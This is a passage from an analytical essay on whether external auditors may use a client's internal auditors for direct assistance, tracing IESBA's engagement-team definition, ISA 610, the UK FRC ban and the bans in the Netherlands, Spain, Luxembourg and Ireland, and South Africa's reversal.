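IESBA's Code sets stricter independence rules for audits of public interest entities, which include listed companies and others whose accounts matter to many outsiders. APESB asked whether auditors should use direct assistance in those audits at all. It suggested extra safeguards if they do, such as having the internal audit department report directly to the audit committee.

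APESB also wanted the Code to describe the threats that direct assistance creates. An internal auditor might go easy on a department because he hopes to work there, which accountants call a self-interest threat. A manager with influence over his work could create an intimidation threat, or a familiarity threat if the two are close. APESB proposed that the external auditor look into the internal auditor's relationships with key staff in the area he will test and how long he has worked for the company.

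IESBA preferred to keep the safeguards in the auditing standard, where external auditors would apply them during their work, and did not want to duplicate them. It also feared that detailed guidance in the Code would make direct assistance look like a core part of an audit. Neither reason explains why listed and private companies should have the same rules. The prohibitions and agreements in ISA 610 are identical for both, although far more people rely on a listed company's accounts and have no other way to check them.

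A reasonable argument for a single set of rules is that large listed companies are more likely than small private ones to have a well-staffed internal audit department and an active audit committee, so the people who assist in their audits may well be better trained and better protected from managers. This argument addresses objectivity and competence, but not the concern that shareholders expect an audit by outsiders, which is part of why the Code is stricter about these companies.

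One respondent proposed tighter limits for every audit. The external auditor would have to repeat procedures in the areas where internal auditors had worked and find minimal variation in the results, and the internal auditors together could not do a significant portion of the audit. IESBA responded by referring readers to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2013), which accompanied the standard. The final text adopted neither limit in that form.

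### Whether the definition answers the objection

Once IESBA had excluded internal auditors from its definition of the engagement team, the critics could no longer argue that direct assistance under ISA 610 breached the Code, but the change did not alter internal auditors' relationship to their employer.

IESBA did not claim to have changed that relationship. Its chair at the time, Ken Dakdduk, said in Accounting Today's *Changes Proposed for Engagement Team Ethics* that the purpose was to "eliminate the perception that the Code and the ISA are in conflict". By that standard the change succeeded, since an external auditor can now obey both texts. But the critics had cited the Code because they thought that the people who test a company's accounts should not work for it, and changing a definition does not show that they were wrong.

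Suppose the audit firm sends a first-year trainee to look up the sixty invoices. The trainee makes no significant judgments, and the external auditor reviews all the results, but the trainee is still not allowed to own shares in the manufacturer because the independence rules apply to everyone on the team. The internal auditor is allowed to do the same task even though his whole salary comes from the manufacturer. The simplicity of the work therefore cannot justify the exception by itself, because it would also exempt the trainee.

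The boards' best defence is that they replaced independence with other controls. A trainee who owns a few shares in the client can sell them, but internal auditors cannot stop being the client's employees for the length of the audit, so requiring independence would amount to a ban on using them. ISA 610 instead limits their work and requires it to be checked, which addresses the harm that independence rules exist to prevent, at least where a recheck would reveal an error.

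The Code also excludes external experts from the team, such as a property valuer whom the auditor consults. IESBA's staff explained in *Revisions to the Code Relating to the Definition of Engagement Team* (2023) that experts' work is too specialised for an auditor to direct and review appropriately, as she would a team member's. That explanation cannot apply to internal auditors, because she is supposed to supervise them more closely than her own staff, so the comparison with experts does little to help the boards.

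The case for excluding borrowed staff from the audit team looks stronger if their results count as evidence from the company, which the team then tests. External auditors already rely on such evidence, including work that internal auditors did for their own programme. One respondent in 2012 argued that using this earlier work affects the audit in a similar way to direct assistance and deserves the same safeguards. But the external auditor receives the earlier work as something the client has produced. In direct assistance, she designs a test that her own team would otherwise perform and gives it to an employee of the client. The more tests she hands over, the harder it becomes to describe the results as merely evidence for the team to examine.

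The new definition removed the conflict between the two texts by changing the wording. The boards' answer to the independence objection is in the conditions that ISA 610 places on direct assistance, and the definition gives anyone who finds those conditions too weak no reason to change their mind.

### Why a national ban does not breach the standard

Opponents could accept this outcome partly because they did not have to permit direct assistance in their own jurisdictions. ISA 610's rules on direct assistance apply only to external auditors who use it, so an auditor can still comply with the standard where the practice is banned, as the IAASB had explained in 2010.

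The AUASB later relied on this reasoning when it adopted Australia's ban, which it said "does not represent a divergence from ISA 610". The standard limits direct assistance but does not require countries to allow it. If a country's rules let internal auditors judge whether the manufacturer's provision for bad debts is adequate, an external auditor who relied on those rules would break one of ISA 610's prohibitions.

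In February 2013 the AUASB's staff thought the "limitations and safeguards" approach had enabled those involved to agree to the new rules. The freedom to ban the practice probably helped as well, because a regulator could drop its resistance internationally and still ban the practice in its own country. But this means that investors who read that an audit followed the international standards cannot tell whether the client's employees carried out some of the tests, unless they also know the national rules.

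### The definition since 2013

In 2020 the IAASB thoroughly revised its definition of the audit team but still excluded external experts and internal auditors who give direct assistance. The revision came in a new version of ISA 220, its standard on managing the quality of an audit. The board had noticed that teams now often work from several places and include people the audit firm does not employ. It decided that anyone else who performs audit procedures should count as a team member, regardless of location or employment status, so that somebody directs and reviews their work.

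At the end of 2022, IESBA unanimously approved a matching definition for its Code, which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023. IESBA had received 49 comment letters on the draft, and its staff reported that respondents generally agreed with both exceptions. The 2012 dispute seems to have subsided, perhaps because the countries that objected most strongly were free to keep or adopt bans.

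IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Relating to the Definition of Engagement Team* (2023) drops the test of whether the firm has "engaged" a person. The definition now covers partners and staff and "any other individuals who perform procedures on the engagement". Under the Code, these can include people from another service provider, which closes the loophole that IDW had found. A staffing agency worker who tests invoices is now plainly on the team.

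This also removes the basis of IESBA's 2012 argument that internal auditors were never on the team. Under the present wording, an internal auditor who looks up sixty invoices for the external auditor performs a procedure on the engagement, and he is not on the team only because the definition expressly excludes him. The critics' description of his role has therefore in effect prevailed, although he still does not have to be independent.

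The current definition also drops the 2013 condition that the external auditor must comply with ISA 610, although a note below the definition refers to the standard for the auditor's responsibilities. IESBA had warned in its 2012 draft that using direct assistance without following the standard would impair the firm's independence, and that the extent would depend on how much the firm used. An auditor who never rechecks the invoices still breaches the auditing standard, but it is less clear than before whether she also breaches the independence rules.

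The Code's definition also no longer includes the 2013 footnote about national bans, although the IAASB kept it in ISA 220. IESBA (2025) has since amended the term again to cover assurance of companies' sustainability reports too. It has also written new ethical provisions on using external experts, the other group outside the team. These provisions take effect in December 2026, according to IESBA's *2025 Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025).

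## The United Kingdom: a practice allowed, then banned

Britain allowed direct assistance before becoming one of the countries that forbid it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets British auditing standards and monitors audit quality. While the international standard left the question open, the British standards included extra guidance that let external auditors use direct assistance in certain circumstances, with safeguards (FRC, 2013). In May 2012 the FRC proposed adopting the IAASB's revised standard, including the material on direct assistance, but by February 2013 it had decided to ban the practice.

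### The reversal

The FRC acknowledged that its decision to ban the practice went against the view of almost everyone who answered the 2012 consultation, according to CIPFA's *Further consultation on timing of prohibiting the use of internal auditors* (2013), a letter from the professional body for accountants in public services. CIPFA had supported the original proposal.

The FRC announced the change on 11 February 2013. On the advice of its Audit and Assurance Council, its board had concluded that using a client's internal auditors as members of the audit team is contrary to the principle of independence. The FRC invited comments until 12 April, but only on when the ban should start.

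According to CIPFA's letter, the FRC asked how often auditors used direct assistance, how much a ban would add to the cost of those audits, and whether a ban might affect audit quality. The FRC asked these questions after it had decided to ban the practice, though the answers would have been useful in making that decision.

The replies did change the start date. The FRC had proposed applying the ban to audits of periods ending on or after 15 March 2014. CIPFA objected that most public bodies had already begun their 2013–14 year, and that some direct assistance involves testing throughout the year. When the FRC (2013) confirmed the ban on 19 June, it said respondents had raised logistical problems for audits already under way. It moved the date to periods ending on or after 15 June 2014, because auditors may plan their use of internal auditors early in the year.

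For many organisations, those three months delayed the ban by a full year. A public body with a 31 March year-end would otherwise have lost direct assistance for the year to March 2014, which had started before the FRC confirmed the ban. Under the final date, it lost direct assistance from the year to March 2015. A company with a June year-end had less time to prepare, since its first affected year began on 1 July 2013, twelve days after the announcement.

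### What the ban covers

A single sentence in paragraph 5-1 of the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 610 (Revised June 2013)* (2013) bans direct assistance in every audit under the British and Irish standards. The FRC left the IAASB's detailed conditions for direct assistance in the text, including the example about the ageing of debts, but declared them inapplicable.

The next sentence extends the ban to component auditors, including those overseas, if the group auditor relies on their work. Suppose the manufacturer is British and owns a factory in a country that permits direct assistance. Local rules may allow the factory's auditor to use the factory's internal auditors, but the auditor cannot use them in any work on which the British group auditor relies.

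| What the manufacturer's internal auditor does | British rules since June 2014 |
|---|---|
| Tests invoices for his own programme, after which the external auditor repeats some of the tests and uses the results | Allowed |
| Tells the external auditor about a suspected fraud | Allowed |
| Looks up sixty invoices on the external auditor's instructions | Banned |
| Does the same at a foreign factory for a component auditor on whose work the group auditor relies | Banned |

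Like Australia's board later, the FRC maintained that its ban does not depart from the international standard.

### What shareholders expect

Nick Land, who sat on the FRC's board and chaired its Audit and Assurance Council, gave the main argument against direct assistance in the FRC's February announcement. He argued that shareholders want auditors who are visibly "free from threats to their independence", and that permitting direct assistance means accepting "lower independence standards for some members of the audit engagement team".

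In Land's wording, the internal auditor is a member of the team, as the European regulators had also held when they opposed IESBA's new definition. Yet in June the FRC copied that definition into its own standards. The British rules thus forbade direct assistance while also defining the audit team to exclude anyone who provided it. The inconsistency has little practical effect, and Land's argument does not depend on the word "team", because a shareholder who expected an outsider to check the invoices would still find that an employee had done it.

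The argument depends on what shareholders expect, and the FRC cited no survey of them in either of its announcements. CIPFA accepted that politicians, regulators, the media and investors had raised concerns about auditors' independence, and linked these to wider doubts about whether the auditors of banks and large listed companies were sceptical enough. In the week of the final ban, a parliamentary commission on banking accused auditors of having been, at worst, "cheerleaders" for banks' questionable reporting. These complaints were about audit firms being too close to their clients' managers, which can happen even when a firm doesn't use the client's staff. But a regulator under pressure to restore confidence in audits may have found direct assistance easy to ban, because most audits could do without it.

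Land's claim about expectations is still plausible. Many shareholders would probably be surprised to hear that the manufacturer's own staff had tested its invoices for the external auditor. They might be less troubled once they learned that the auditor had chosen the invoices and rechecked some of them. A survey could have asked investors what they thought before and after explaining the safeguards. If most had stopped objecting, the FRC could have required auditors to disclose direct assistance instead of banning it.

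### Whether direct assistance had done any harm

The audit firm Ernst & Young publicly disputed the need for a ban. Hywel Ball, the firm's head of assurance in the UK and Ireland, said in Accountancy Age's *FRC draws line between internal and external audit staff* that restricted direct assistance was "a reasonably common feature" of external audits and had not impaired their quality. He added that it had not worried companies' stakeholders, and that a ban would make it harder to plan audits covering several locations.

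Ball gave no figures for how common the practice was. CIPFA called it "relatively rare" in public-sector audits, but they could both be right if it was more common at large private companies. Ball was well placed to know what his own firm did, but the firm had an interest in keeping a cheaper source of labour.

Ball's claim about quality is harder to assess. If an internal auditor left a mismatch out of his notes and the external auditor did not recheck that invoice, neither the firm nor the shareholders would find out. Few known failures could mean that direct assistance was safe or that its errors stayed hidden. To tell which, someone would have to compare similar audits with and without borrowed staff, for example by counting how often companies later had to correct their accounts, and Ball did not offer such a comparison.

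The FRC did not produce evidence of harm either. It inspects audits, so it was better placed than most to notice if direct assistance had led to bad ones. But it mentioned no such case when it announced or confirmed the ban, which is consistent with Ball's statement.

The lack of complaints from stakeholders is less surprising, because an ordinary audit opinion does not tell shareholders who looked up the invoices, and so most had no occasion to object. Ball's remark shows that the practice had not caused a scandal, but it is little evidence of what shareholders would have thought had they known.

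Even good evidence that quality had not suffered would not have fully answered the FRC's argument. Land argued that auditors should be seen to be independent, and a check by a client's employee does not meet that expectation even if it is accurate. Without evidence of harm, there is little reason to support the ban unless one thinks that investors need a visible sign of independence as well as accurate accounts.

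### How different the risk is from other evidence

CIPFA argued that the risks of direct assistance do not differ significantly from those of other evidence that comes from the client. An external auditor may use tests that internal auditors did for their own programme or the work of an expert whom management hired, and may rely on the company's controls after testing them. CIPFA added that direct assistance covers only the less complex tests, and that the external auditor supervises and reviews them.

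The FRC's ban is hardest to defend when compared with the treatment of internal audit's own programme, because the same employees do the work in both cases. Suppose the manufacturer's internal auditor tests sixty invoices in October for a report to the board. The external auditor may use his results, subject to the usual checks. But British rules don't allow her to pick sixty invoices herself in January and have him check them under her supervision, even though this gives her more control. He cannot leave awkward invoices out of the sample, and she can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the rest of the sample.

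One could reply that direct assistance reveals more of the audit plan to the company, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. The FRC's standard suggests that an external auditor who intends to use internal audit's own work should discuss with the internal auditors the timing of that work, the sample sizes and the size of error that would matter to the accounts. They can learn a good deal from this discussion. They would not normally learn which invoices the external auditor plans to examine herself, whereas in direct assistance they have to know which ones are in her sample.

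CIPFA's other comparisons are weaker. If the manufacturer hires a valuer for its factory, the valuer is helping to prepare the company's accounts, and the external auditor then examines the valuation. The external auditor also tests the company's controls before relying on them. But an internal auditor who gives direct assistance does some of the audit testing himself, and the external auditor repeats only part of it.

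The ban can reasonably be defended as a way to protect the appearance of independence, on the grounds that investors know a company supplies the evidence for its own audit but do not expect it to supply the auditors. It is harder to defend as a judgment about reliability. The external auditor also does less testing herself when she uses internal audit's own work, so company employees replace some of her work with or without direct assistance.

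CIPFA also asked why the ban should apply to every audit. It accepted that the FRC should respond to investors in listed companies, who ultimately pay for those audits, but doubted that people who rely on the accounts of smaller companies, charities and public bodies had the same concerns. In its announcements, the FRC refers to shareholders and investors but does not explain why a charity needs the same rule. Donors may, however, want an independent audit as much as shareholders do. A single rule is also easier to enforce, and an exemption would not have helped the smallest organisations, because they rarely have internal auditors.

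The ban raised the cost of audits that had used direct assistance. CIPFA expected the increase would often be significant relative to the cost of the audit, but gave no estimate. If an internal auditor's help saves 30 hours after subtracting the extra review time, losing it adds 10 percent to an audit that took 300 hours with that help, but only 1 percent to one that took 3,000. CIPFA also thought that many auditors avoided direct assistance unless the savings substantially outweighed the cost of reviewing the work. When asked about other effects, including on audit quality, it had nothing specific to report.

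### Whether the ban discouraged cooperation

Six years later, external auditors in Britain seemed to be making little use of internal audit, even where the rules allowed it. Sir Donald Brydon led an independent review of auditing at the government's invitation. In *Assess, Assure and Inform*, Brydon (2019) wrote that he had often heard the British version of ISA 610 was complex to follow, and that as a result there was "very limited use made of internal audit by external auditors". He suggested reviewing the standard to encourage greater but still appropriate use. He also wanted external and internal auditors to share all relevant information before the external auditor set the audit plan.

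Brydon's remark is evidence of what people in the field believed. He received 120 written submissions, according to the government's page on the review, *The quality and effectiveness of audit*, but he did not say how many complained about ISA 610. One complaint came from ICAS, Scotland's institute of chartered accountants, which writes in its *Brydon recommendations* that it had raised the need for a review of the standard. Brydon also gave no figures for how much external auditors used internal audit in 2019 or before the ban.

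He also blamed the standard's complexity, not the ban on direct assistance. The ban is one of the standard's simpler rules. The complicated part is deciding whether and how far to use internal audit's own work, and recording the reasons. The IAASB wrote those requirements, so they also apply in countries that adopted its standard and permit direct assistance.

The Chartered IIA, which represents internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, has since linked the problem to the ban. In its *Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors’ Response to the Proposed International Standard* (2025), it accepted the principle of protecting independence. But it feared that a similar ban for sustainability reports would repeat the "unintended consequences" of ISA 610 by discouraging external and internal auditors from talking to each other. It thought they would then duplicate work, share fewer insights and perhaps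 cost companies more.

For example, an external auditor might learn in September that the internal auditor will test sixty invoices for his own programme in October. She is allowed to discuss his sample size with him. But if she asks him to add twenty invoices of her choice and tells him how to check them, she comes close to directing his work, and direction is part of the definition of direct assistance. A cautious auditor might decide it is safer not to discuss the tests with him at all.

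Early press coverage gives this explanation some support. In June 2013, Accountancy Age reported that the FRC had prohibited external auditors from "seeking help or guidance" from internal audit and would completely separate the two teams. The ban did neither, since external auditors could still question internal auditors and use their work. If a trade magazine for accountants could misread the rule, some auditors may have done so too, but one article does not establish how many did, or whether they still misunderstood the rule after reading the standard.

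The Chartered IIA offered no measurements of its own. It quoted Brydon, who gave a different explanation. It also gave examples of internal auditors working on sustainability, such as NatWest's team reviewing the bank's part in a climate stress test in 2021. These examples suggest that external auditors could gain from cooperation, but they don't suggest that the ban prevents it. The institute also has an interest in external auditors making more use of its members' work.

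Figures for the years before and after 2014 would not show whether the ban reduced the use of internal audit's own work, because the FRC introduced the ban and the revised requirements for using that work on the same date. Either could have caused a decline. Comparing Britain with a country that adopted the same requirements but continued to permit direct assistance would be more informative. If the use of internal audit's own work had fallen equally in both, the ban would be an unlikely cause. On the evidence that Brydon and the Chartered IIA give, the ban may have discouraged cooperation, but the complexity of the standard is at least as likely to be the reason.

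### The extension to sustainability reports

Many companies now report on matters such as greenhouse gas emissions, and some hire an outsider to check the figures. In November 2024 the IAASB published an international standard for these checks, ISSA 5000, which accountants and other practitioners can use. The FRC consulted on a British version from 29 May to 31 July 2025 (*ISSA (UK) 5000 Consultation*, 2025) and issued it on 12 November.

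The FRC wanted to stay close to the international text so that firms working in several countries could use the British standard easily. Its *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2025) reports only one modification, a ban on direct assistance. Under the British standard, an outside practitioner checking the manufacturer's published carbon emissions may not have the company's internal auditor compare the figures with the fuel bills.

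The FRC received 25 responses, from nine firms or groups of firms, seven professional bodies, three companies, three representative groups, two investors and one provider of assurance methods. It reported that a majority in every category agreed with the ban, but did not give the numbers for and against.

This was a large change from 2012, when almost all respondents had disagreed with the position the FRC adopted. But the question had also changed, since by 2025 a ban had applied to financial audits for more than a decade. Supporters of the new ban pointed out that it matched the existing one, and a respondent could want the same rule for both kinds of work without thinking that the FRC had been right in 2013.

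Some respondents feared that the ban would discourage cooperation with internal audit and lead to duplicated work. CIPFA asked the FRC to reconsider it, at least while sustainability assurance was still developing. It argued that this work may need people with more varied skills than a financial audit does, and that other jurisdictions allow direct assistance. The need for varied skills is a better argument for direct assistance than saving hours on invoices. An internal auditor who has spent years inspecting factories may understand a gas meter better than the practitioner does. But the more the practitioner needs the internal auditor's expertise, the less able she is to review his work, and she can hire an independent engineer instead.

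The FRC replied that internal audit is not independent of the company, and that direct assistance might reduce the confidence outside assurance gives the market. Land had made essentially the same argument in 2013. In response to requests for guidance, the FRC added a cross-reference to paragraph 59 in A29, the paragraph that explains the ban. Paragraph 59 sets out what a practitioner must do to use internal audit's own work.

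The Chartered IIA had asked for more than a cross-reference. It wanted examples of permitted and forbidden cooperation, and a sentence telling practitioners to maintain an "open, constructive, and cooperative relationship" with internal audit. The cross-reference makes readers less likely to mistake the ban for a ban on all use of internal audit, but it does not help a practitioner decide whether she may ask an internal auditor to add twenty fuel bills to his own sample.

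The new ban is also easier to avoid than the one for financial audits. British law does not require companies to have their sustainability reports checked, and does not prescribe a standard for those that do. The FRC noted that practitioners can already use the international standard, so one who wants direct assistance can choose it. Readers of the resulting report would have to notice that the practitioner had followed ISSA 5000 rather than ISSA (UK) 5000. The FRC expected the British version to add no costs because it added no requirements, but practitioners who would otherwise have used a client's staff lose the savings from doing so.

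The FRC was less strict about other ethical rules. It relied on IESBA's Code for sustainability assurance instead of extending its own Ethical Standard. Direct assistance was the only point where it thought the international text needed changing for Britain. The British standard applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, though practitioners may use it earlier.

### Calls to review ISA (UK) 610

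The Chartered IIA asked for an "urgent review" of ISA (UK) 610 in the same consultation. It cited Brydon but conceded that his suggestion may not have been a formal recommendation. In its letter, the institute asked for greater but still appropriate use of internal audit and did not ask the FRC to legalise direct assistance in financial audits.

The FRC's announcements in the first half of 2026 concerned other standards. ICAS's *FRC announcements* describes a new consultation on ISA (UK) 270 and ISA (UK) 250, which covers companies' compliance with laws and regulations. In June the FRC (2026) revised ISA (UK) 700, 701 and 720 to make auditors' reports shorter and clearer.

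In January the government had decided not to proceed with its audit reform bill in that session of Parliament, according to the Chartered IIA's *Advocacy roundup*. That need not delay a review of ISA (UK) 610, since the FRC revised the other three standards without the bill. But the institute's priorities may have shifted. Its *Advocacy Round-up* (2026) describes lobbying on internal controls, cyber security, late payments and the FRC's legal status, but does not mention the standard the institute had wanted reviewed urgently a year before.

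## Continental Europe and South Africa: bans kept and a ban withdrawn

Many other countries banned direct assistance around the same time as Britain. In May 2015, a footnote in AUASB's *Internal Audit* (2015), a bulletin for Australian auditors of international groups, listed 17 countries with the same ban as Australia: the United Kingdom, Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. South Africa's regulator also decided to ban direct assistance, but dropped the ban three months later, in 2014.

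### Checking the 2015 list

The AUASB did not claim that its list was complete, and it gave no legal source for any country. The list left out Ireland, where the British standard of June 2013 also applied. Eight of the eleven European regulators that had opposed IESBA's new definition came from countries on the list. The other three came from the Czech Republic, Romania and Switzerland, which are not on it. Those three regulators may have failed to get a ban at home, or the list may have more gaps.

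According to a survey from the previous month, FEE's *Overview of ISA Adoption in the European Union* (2015), nine of the listed countries had adopted the international standards without national additions, apart from some interpretative notes in Luxembourg. These countries could still have had bans in other rules. The Netherlands, one of the nine, had put its ban in a separate set of rules for audit firms. Any ban in Bulgaria or Estonia, also among the nine, would likewise have to come from outside the auditing standard, but the AUASB did not identify such a rule.

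France, Germany and Portugal had not adopted the international standards. FEE reported that they were waiting for the European Commission to adopt the standards for the whole EU. Meanwhile, according to FEE, they used national standards, which in France and Germany were largely based on the international ones. The three countries therefore did not need to add a ban to ISA 610. They could leave direct assistance out of their own standards or rely on their laws on independence.

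### The independence rule in EU law

Most of the countries on the list belong to the EU, whose Audit Directive covers statutory audits (audits required by law). The EU amended the directive in April 2014. Better Regulation's *Article 22 Independence and objectivity* reproduces the directive's rule on independence. Member states must ensure that the auditor, the audit firm and anyone else who can "directly or indirectly influence the outcome" of the audit are independent of the company and take no part in its decisions. They must be independent at least during the period the accounts cover and during the audit.

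The manufacturer's internal auditor seems to fall under this rule when he looks up sixty invoices. If he leaves a large mismatch out of his notes, the external auditor may approve accounts that she would otherwise have questioned, so he can influence the outcome at least indirectly. He is also the manufacturer's employee, and the audit firm could not solve that problem by hiring him in January, because he worked for the manufacturer during the year under audit.

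But read that broadly, the rule would also cover the clerk who fetches the invoices and the finance director who answers the external auditor's questions. Either could mislead her, and no audit could take place if both had to be independent of the company. The rule presumably applies only to people who work on the external auditor's side, so the dispute is again over whether the internal auditor is one of them. He is closer to her side than the clerk is, because he performs her test on her instructions.

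Article 22 therefore gives regulators a strong argument for a ban, but it does not mention internal auditors, so states have to decide how it applies to them. The EU also had no common auditing standard that settled the question. The Commission had the power to adopt the international standards but, as FEE noted in April 2015, had set no timetable for doing so. Even if it had adopted ISA 610 unchanged, countries could have kept their bans, because the standard does not override national law.

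The amended wording also cannot be the reason for the earliest bans. Regulators raised their objection with IESBA in 2012, and the FRC confirmed the British ban ten months before the EU amended the directive.

### Luxembourg and Ireland: a paragraph added to the standard

Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, bans direct assistance in its one-page *Luxembourg Supplement to International Standard on Auditing 610 (Revised 2013)*. Paragraph 5-1 forbids it in statutory audits under the international standards and in any component auditor's work that the group auditor relies on. It then declares the IAASB's conditions for direct assistance inapplicable.

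The CSSF probably took this paragraph from the British standard. The two paragraphs have the same number, and both extend to overseas component auditors. A footnote also refers to "ISA 610 (Revised June 2013)", the FRC's title for its own edition. The IAASB's original has no month in its title.

Ireland used the joint British and Irish standard until its audit supervisor, IAASA, issued a separate one. Paragraph 5-1 of IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* repeats the ban, with the same extension to group audits. The standard applies to periods starting on or after 17 June 2016 if the auditor gives an opinion on or after 1 February 2017. A footnote dates the ban from periods starting a year later, which looks like a misprint because the earlier joint standard already forbade direct assistance.

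The Irish ban covers every audit under the Irish standards, while Luxembourg's covers only statutory audits. If the manufacturer were a Luxembourg company too small to need a statutory audit, and its bank asked for an audit anyway, paragraph 5-1 would not stop the external auditor from using the manufacturer's internal audit staff. This gap matters little in practice, because companies of that size rarely have internal auditors.

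### Spain: a consequence of the audit law

Spain's regulator, the Instituto de Contabilidad y Auditoría de Cuentas, presented the ban as something the law already required. It adopted a Spanish version of the 2013 standard in its *Resolución de 14 de octubre de 2021* (2021). There it acknowledged that the international text allows direct assistance where national law does not forbid it, but explained that the practice would breach the independence rules in Spain's 2015 audit act and the regulations under it. Wherever the standard mentions direct assistance, the regulator added a boxed note saying that the option is not available in Spain.

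Two professional bodies submitted the text, and the regulator opened it to public comment for two months but received no comments. In Britain, almost everyone who responded to the FRC's 2012 consultation had disagreed with the position it finally adopted. Spanish auditors had less reason to respond, because their regulator treated the ban as settled law and their comments could not change the audit act.

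The Spanish standard applied to financial years starting from 1 January 2022, almost seven years after the AUASB bulletin listed Spain. Until then, Spanish auditors worked under a version of the older ISA 610. The audit act that the regulator cited also dates from July 2015, two months after the bulletin. If the AUASB was right that Spain had a ban, the ban must have come from earlier independence rules or the regulator's reading of them. The regulator had already told IESBA in 2012 that direct assistance was incompatible with independence.

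A further resolution in April 2024 repealed the text of the 2021 standards. The repeal alone should not have made direct assistance lawful, because the Instituto de Contabilidad y Auditoría de Cuentas had based the ban on the audit act and used the standard only to explain it.

### The Netherlands: a ban that does not mention direct assistance

The pressure for a Dutch ban came from the AFM, which regulates financial markets and audit firms. Accountant (2012), a Dutch professional magazine, reported that the AFM had opposed direct assistance in IESBA's 2012 consultation. The AFM mainly argued that an external auditor cannot guarantee her independence if her assistants work for the company she is auditing.

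Members of the NBA, the Dutch professional body for accountants, adopted the rule at a meeting in June 2014, and the finance minister approved it in July. The AFM did not write the rule. Article 24a of the NBA's *Verordening accountantsorganisaties* (2014) requires audit firms to ensure that external auditors who use the work of a client's internal auditors in a statutory audit do so in the way described in paragraph 1(a) of the Dutch Standard 610. The rule applied to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2015.

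Paragraph 1 of ISA 610 describes two ways of using internal auditors' work: (a) the external auditor uses work that the internal audit function has done, or (b) internal auditors give direct assistance. Because Article 24a mentions only (a), it amounts to a ban on (b).

The indirect wording caused some uncertainty. Koopmans's *Minder directe ondersteuning, meer ‘steunen op’* (2014), an article for the same magazine, states in its summary that internal auditors may no longer give direct assistance, but its first paragraph describes the change as strong discouragement, not an explicit ban. The summary seems closer to the text of the rule, since a firm that allowed direct assistance in a statutory audit could hardly claim that its auditors had complied with paragraph 1(a). Article 9 of NBA's *Verordening accountantsorganisaties 2025* (2024), which replaced the earlier rules, repeats the requirement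 almost word for word.

### What Dutch companies lost

Koopmans interviewed a Deloitte board member and the heads of internal audit at two large organisations. Direct assistance was not widespread in the Netherlands, but it occurred regularly, mostly at larger companies with large internal audit departments. The health insurer VGZ usually lent its external auditor three of its 24 internal auditors, for about 400 to 600 hours. According to Deloitte's Marco van der Vegte, internal auditors mostly worked in areas without significant risks, such as fixed assets.

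Paul Grimmelikhuizen, who headed internal audit at the postal company PostNL, thought the AFM exaggerated the loyalty problem. In his view, internal auditors had nothing to gain by hiding information from the external auditor. This may be true of most of them, but the AFM objected to their working for the company at all. He accepted that its reasoning made sense from a formal point of view.

The companies also differed in whom they lent. Van der Vegte mostly saw younger internal auditors, some of whom needed audit hours for their professional training. Grimmelikhuizen preferred experienced people, because he thought it took several years to learn PostNL's complex processes and get to know the staff. Long-serving internal auditors can probably spot more, but they are also more likely to have friends in the departments they test. Trainees have fewer ties but know less about the company, so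 the external auditor gains little from using them except cheaper labour.

Van der Vegte expected the ban to raise costs, since external auditors would have to do more of the work themselves, and to reduce the exchange of specialist knowledge between them and internal auditors. He and Grimmelikhuizen suggested that trainees spend six months at the audit firm, where they could collect their hours on a different client. This avoids the independence problem in most cases, because the trainees would not be testing their own employer's accounts.

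VGZ planned to make up for much of the loss in a way the rules allowed. Its head of internal audit, Joop Winterink, was discussing extra tests with the external auditor. Internal audit would test selected items in the accounts under its own responsibility, and the external auditor would review the results and perhaps do further checks. The same employees might therefore examine the same invoices as before, but the external auditor would have less control over how they did it. If regulators worry mainly about the reliability of employees' work, this change is not obviously an improvement.

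### Cooperation after the Dutch ban

A survey four years later gives some idea of how auditors cooperated under the ban. For the NBA's *Ketenkracht* (2020), a members' group sent questionnaires in 2019 to 177 heads of internal audit and their external auditors, but only 57 internal audit departments and 18 external auditors replied.

| Form of cooperation in the audit of the accounts | Internal audit departments | External auditors |
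|---|---|---|
| They share reports and risk analyses | 97% | 78% |
| The external auditor relies on internal audit's work under Standard 610 | 25% | 22% |
| The external auditor uses internal audit's work in some other way | 47% | 28% |
| They do not cooperate | 9% | 6% |

These answers are a reason to doubt the Chartered IIA's fear, raised in Britain, that a ban on direct assistance would stop internal and external auditors from talking to each other. More than 90 percent of the internal audit departments also had regular formal meetings with the external auditor. But departments that had a good relationship with the external auditor may have been more willing to answer, and there were no earlier figures for comparison.

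External auditors made less formal use of internal audit's work, and two respondents gave reasons unrelated to the ban. An internal auditor wrote that the external auditor relied on his department's work in substance, but found it more efficient to do extra tests than to meet all the requirements of Standard 610. An external auditor said that AFM inspections had made her firm strict about those requirements, which limited its use of internal audit. In Britain, Brydon had heard a similar complaint about the standard's complexity.

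The NBA cites work by Rabobank's internal auditors as an example of good practice. They tested the bank's provisions for bad loans in depth, and PwC, the external auditor, made intensive use of the results. Such provisions involve a lot of judgment, so under ISA 610 a client's staff could give direct assistance only with the more mechanical parts. The standard also requires external auditors to do more of the work themselves when they use internal audit's own results in such areas, but it does not bar internal auditors from working on them. A ban on direct assistance may therefore move company staff away from simple, closely supervised checks and towards work that is harder for an outsider to review.

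The work on the bank's sustainability figures was even closer to direct assistance. PwC gave direction, while internal audit prepared the audit plan and did the work. Because internal audit wrote the plan, the work can be described as internal audit's own. In any case, the Dutch rule covers only statutory audits, and PwC was doing a more limited review of these figures.

### South Africa's reversal

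South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, announced in *IAASB Releases ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (May 2013) that its standards committee would consider the revised standard the following month. In February 2014, the regulator's board decided to prohibit direct assistance. The committee requested a wider consultation to find out how often and how extensively auditors used it. After seeing the outcome, the board decided on 27 May to allow it.

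IRBA published the decision on 3 July in *The use of direct assistance by internal audit to an external auditor* (2014). It kept the international start date, so the rules applied to audits of periods ending on or after 15 December 2014, but auditors could adopt them earlier. The February ban could have affected only a few audits, if any, before IRBA withdrew it.

Auditors who use direct assistance have to follow all the international conditions, and the partner in charge remains fully responsible for the audit. The IRBA also warned that it would inspect audit files for compliance. An inspector can check whether a file contains the written agreements and whether the external auditor rechecked some of the work against the invoices, but cannot tell from the file whether an internal auditor kept quiet about something they had seen.

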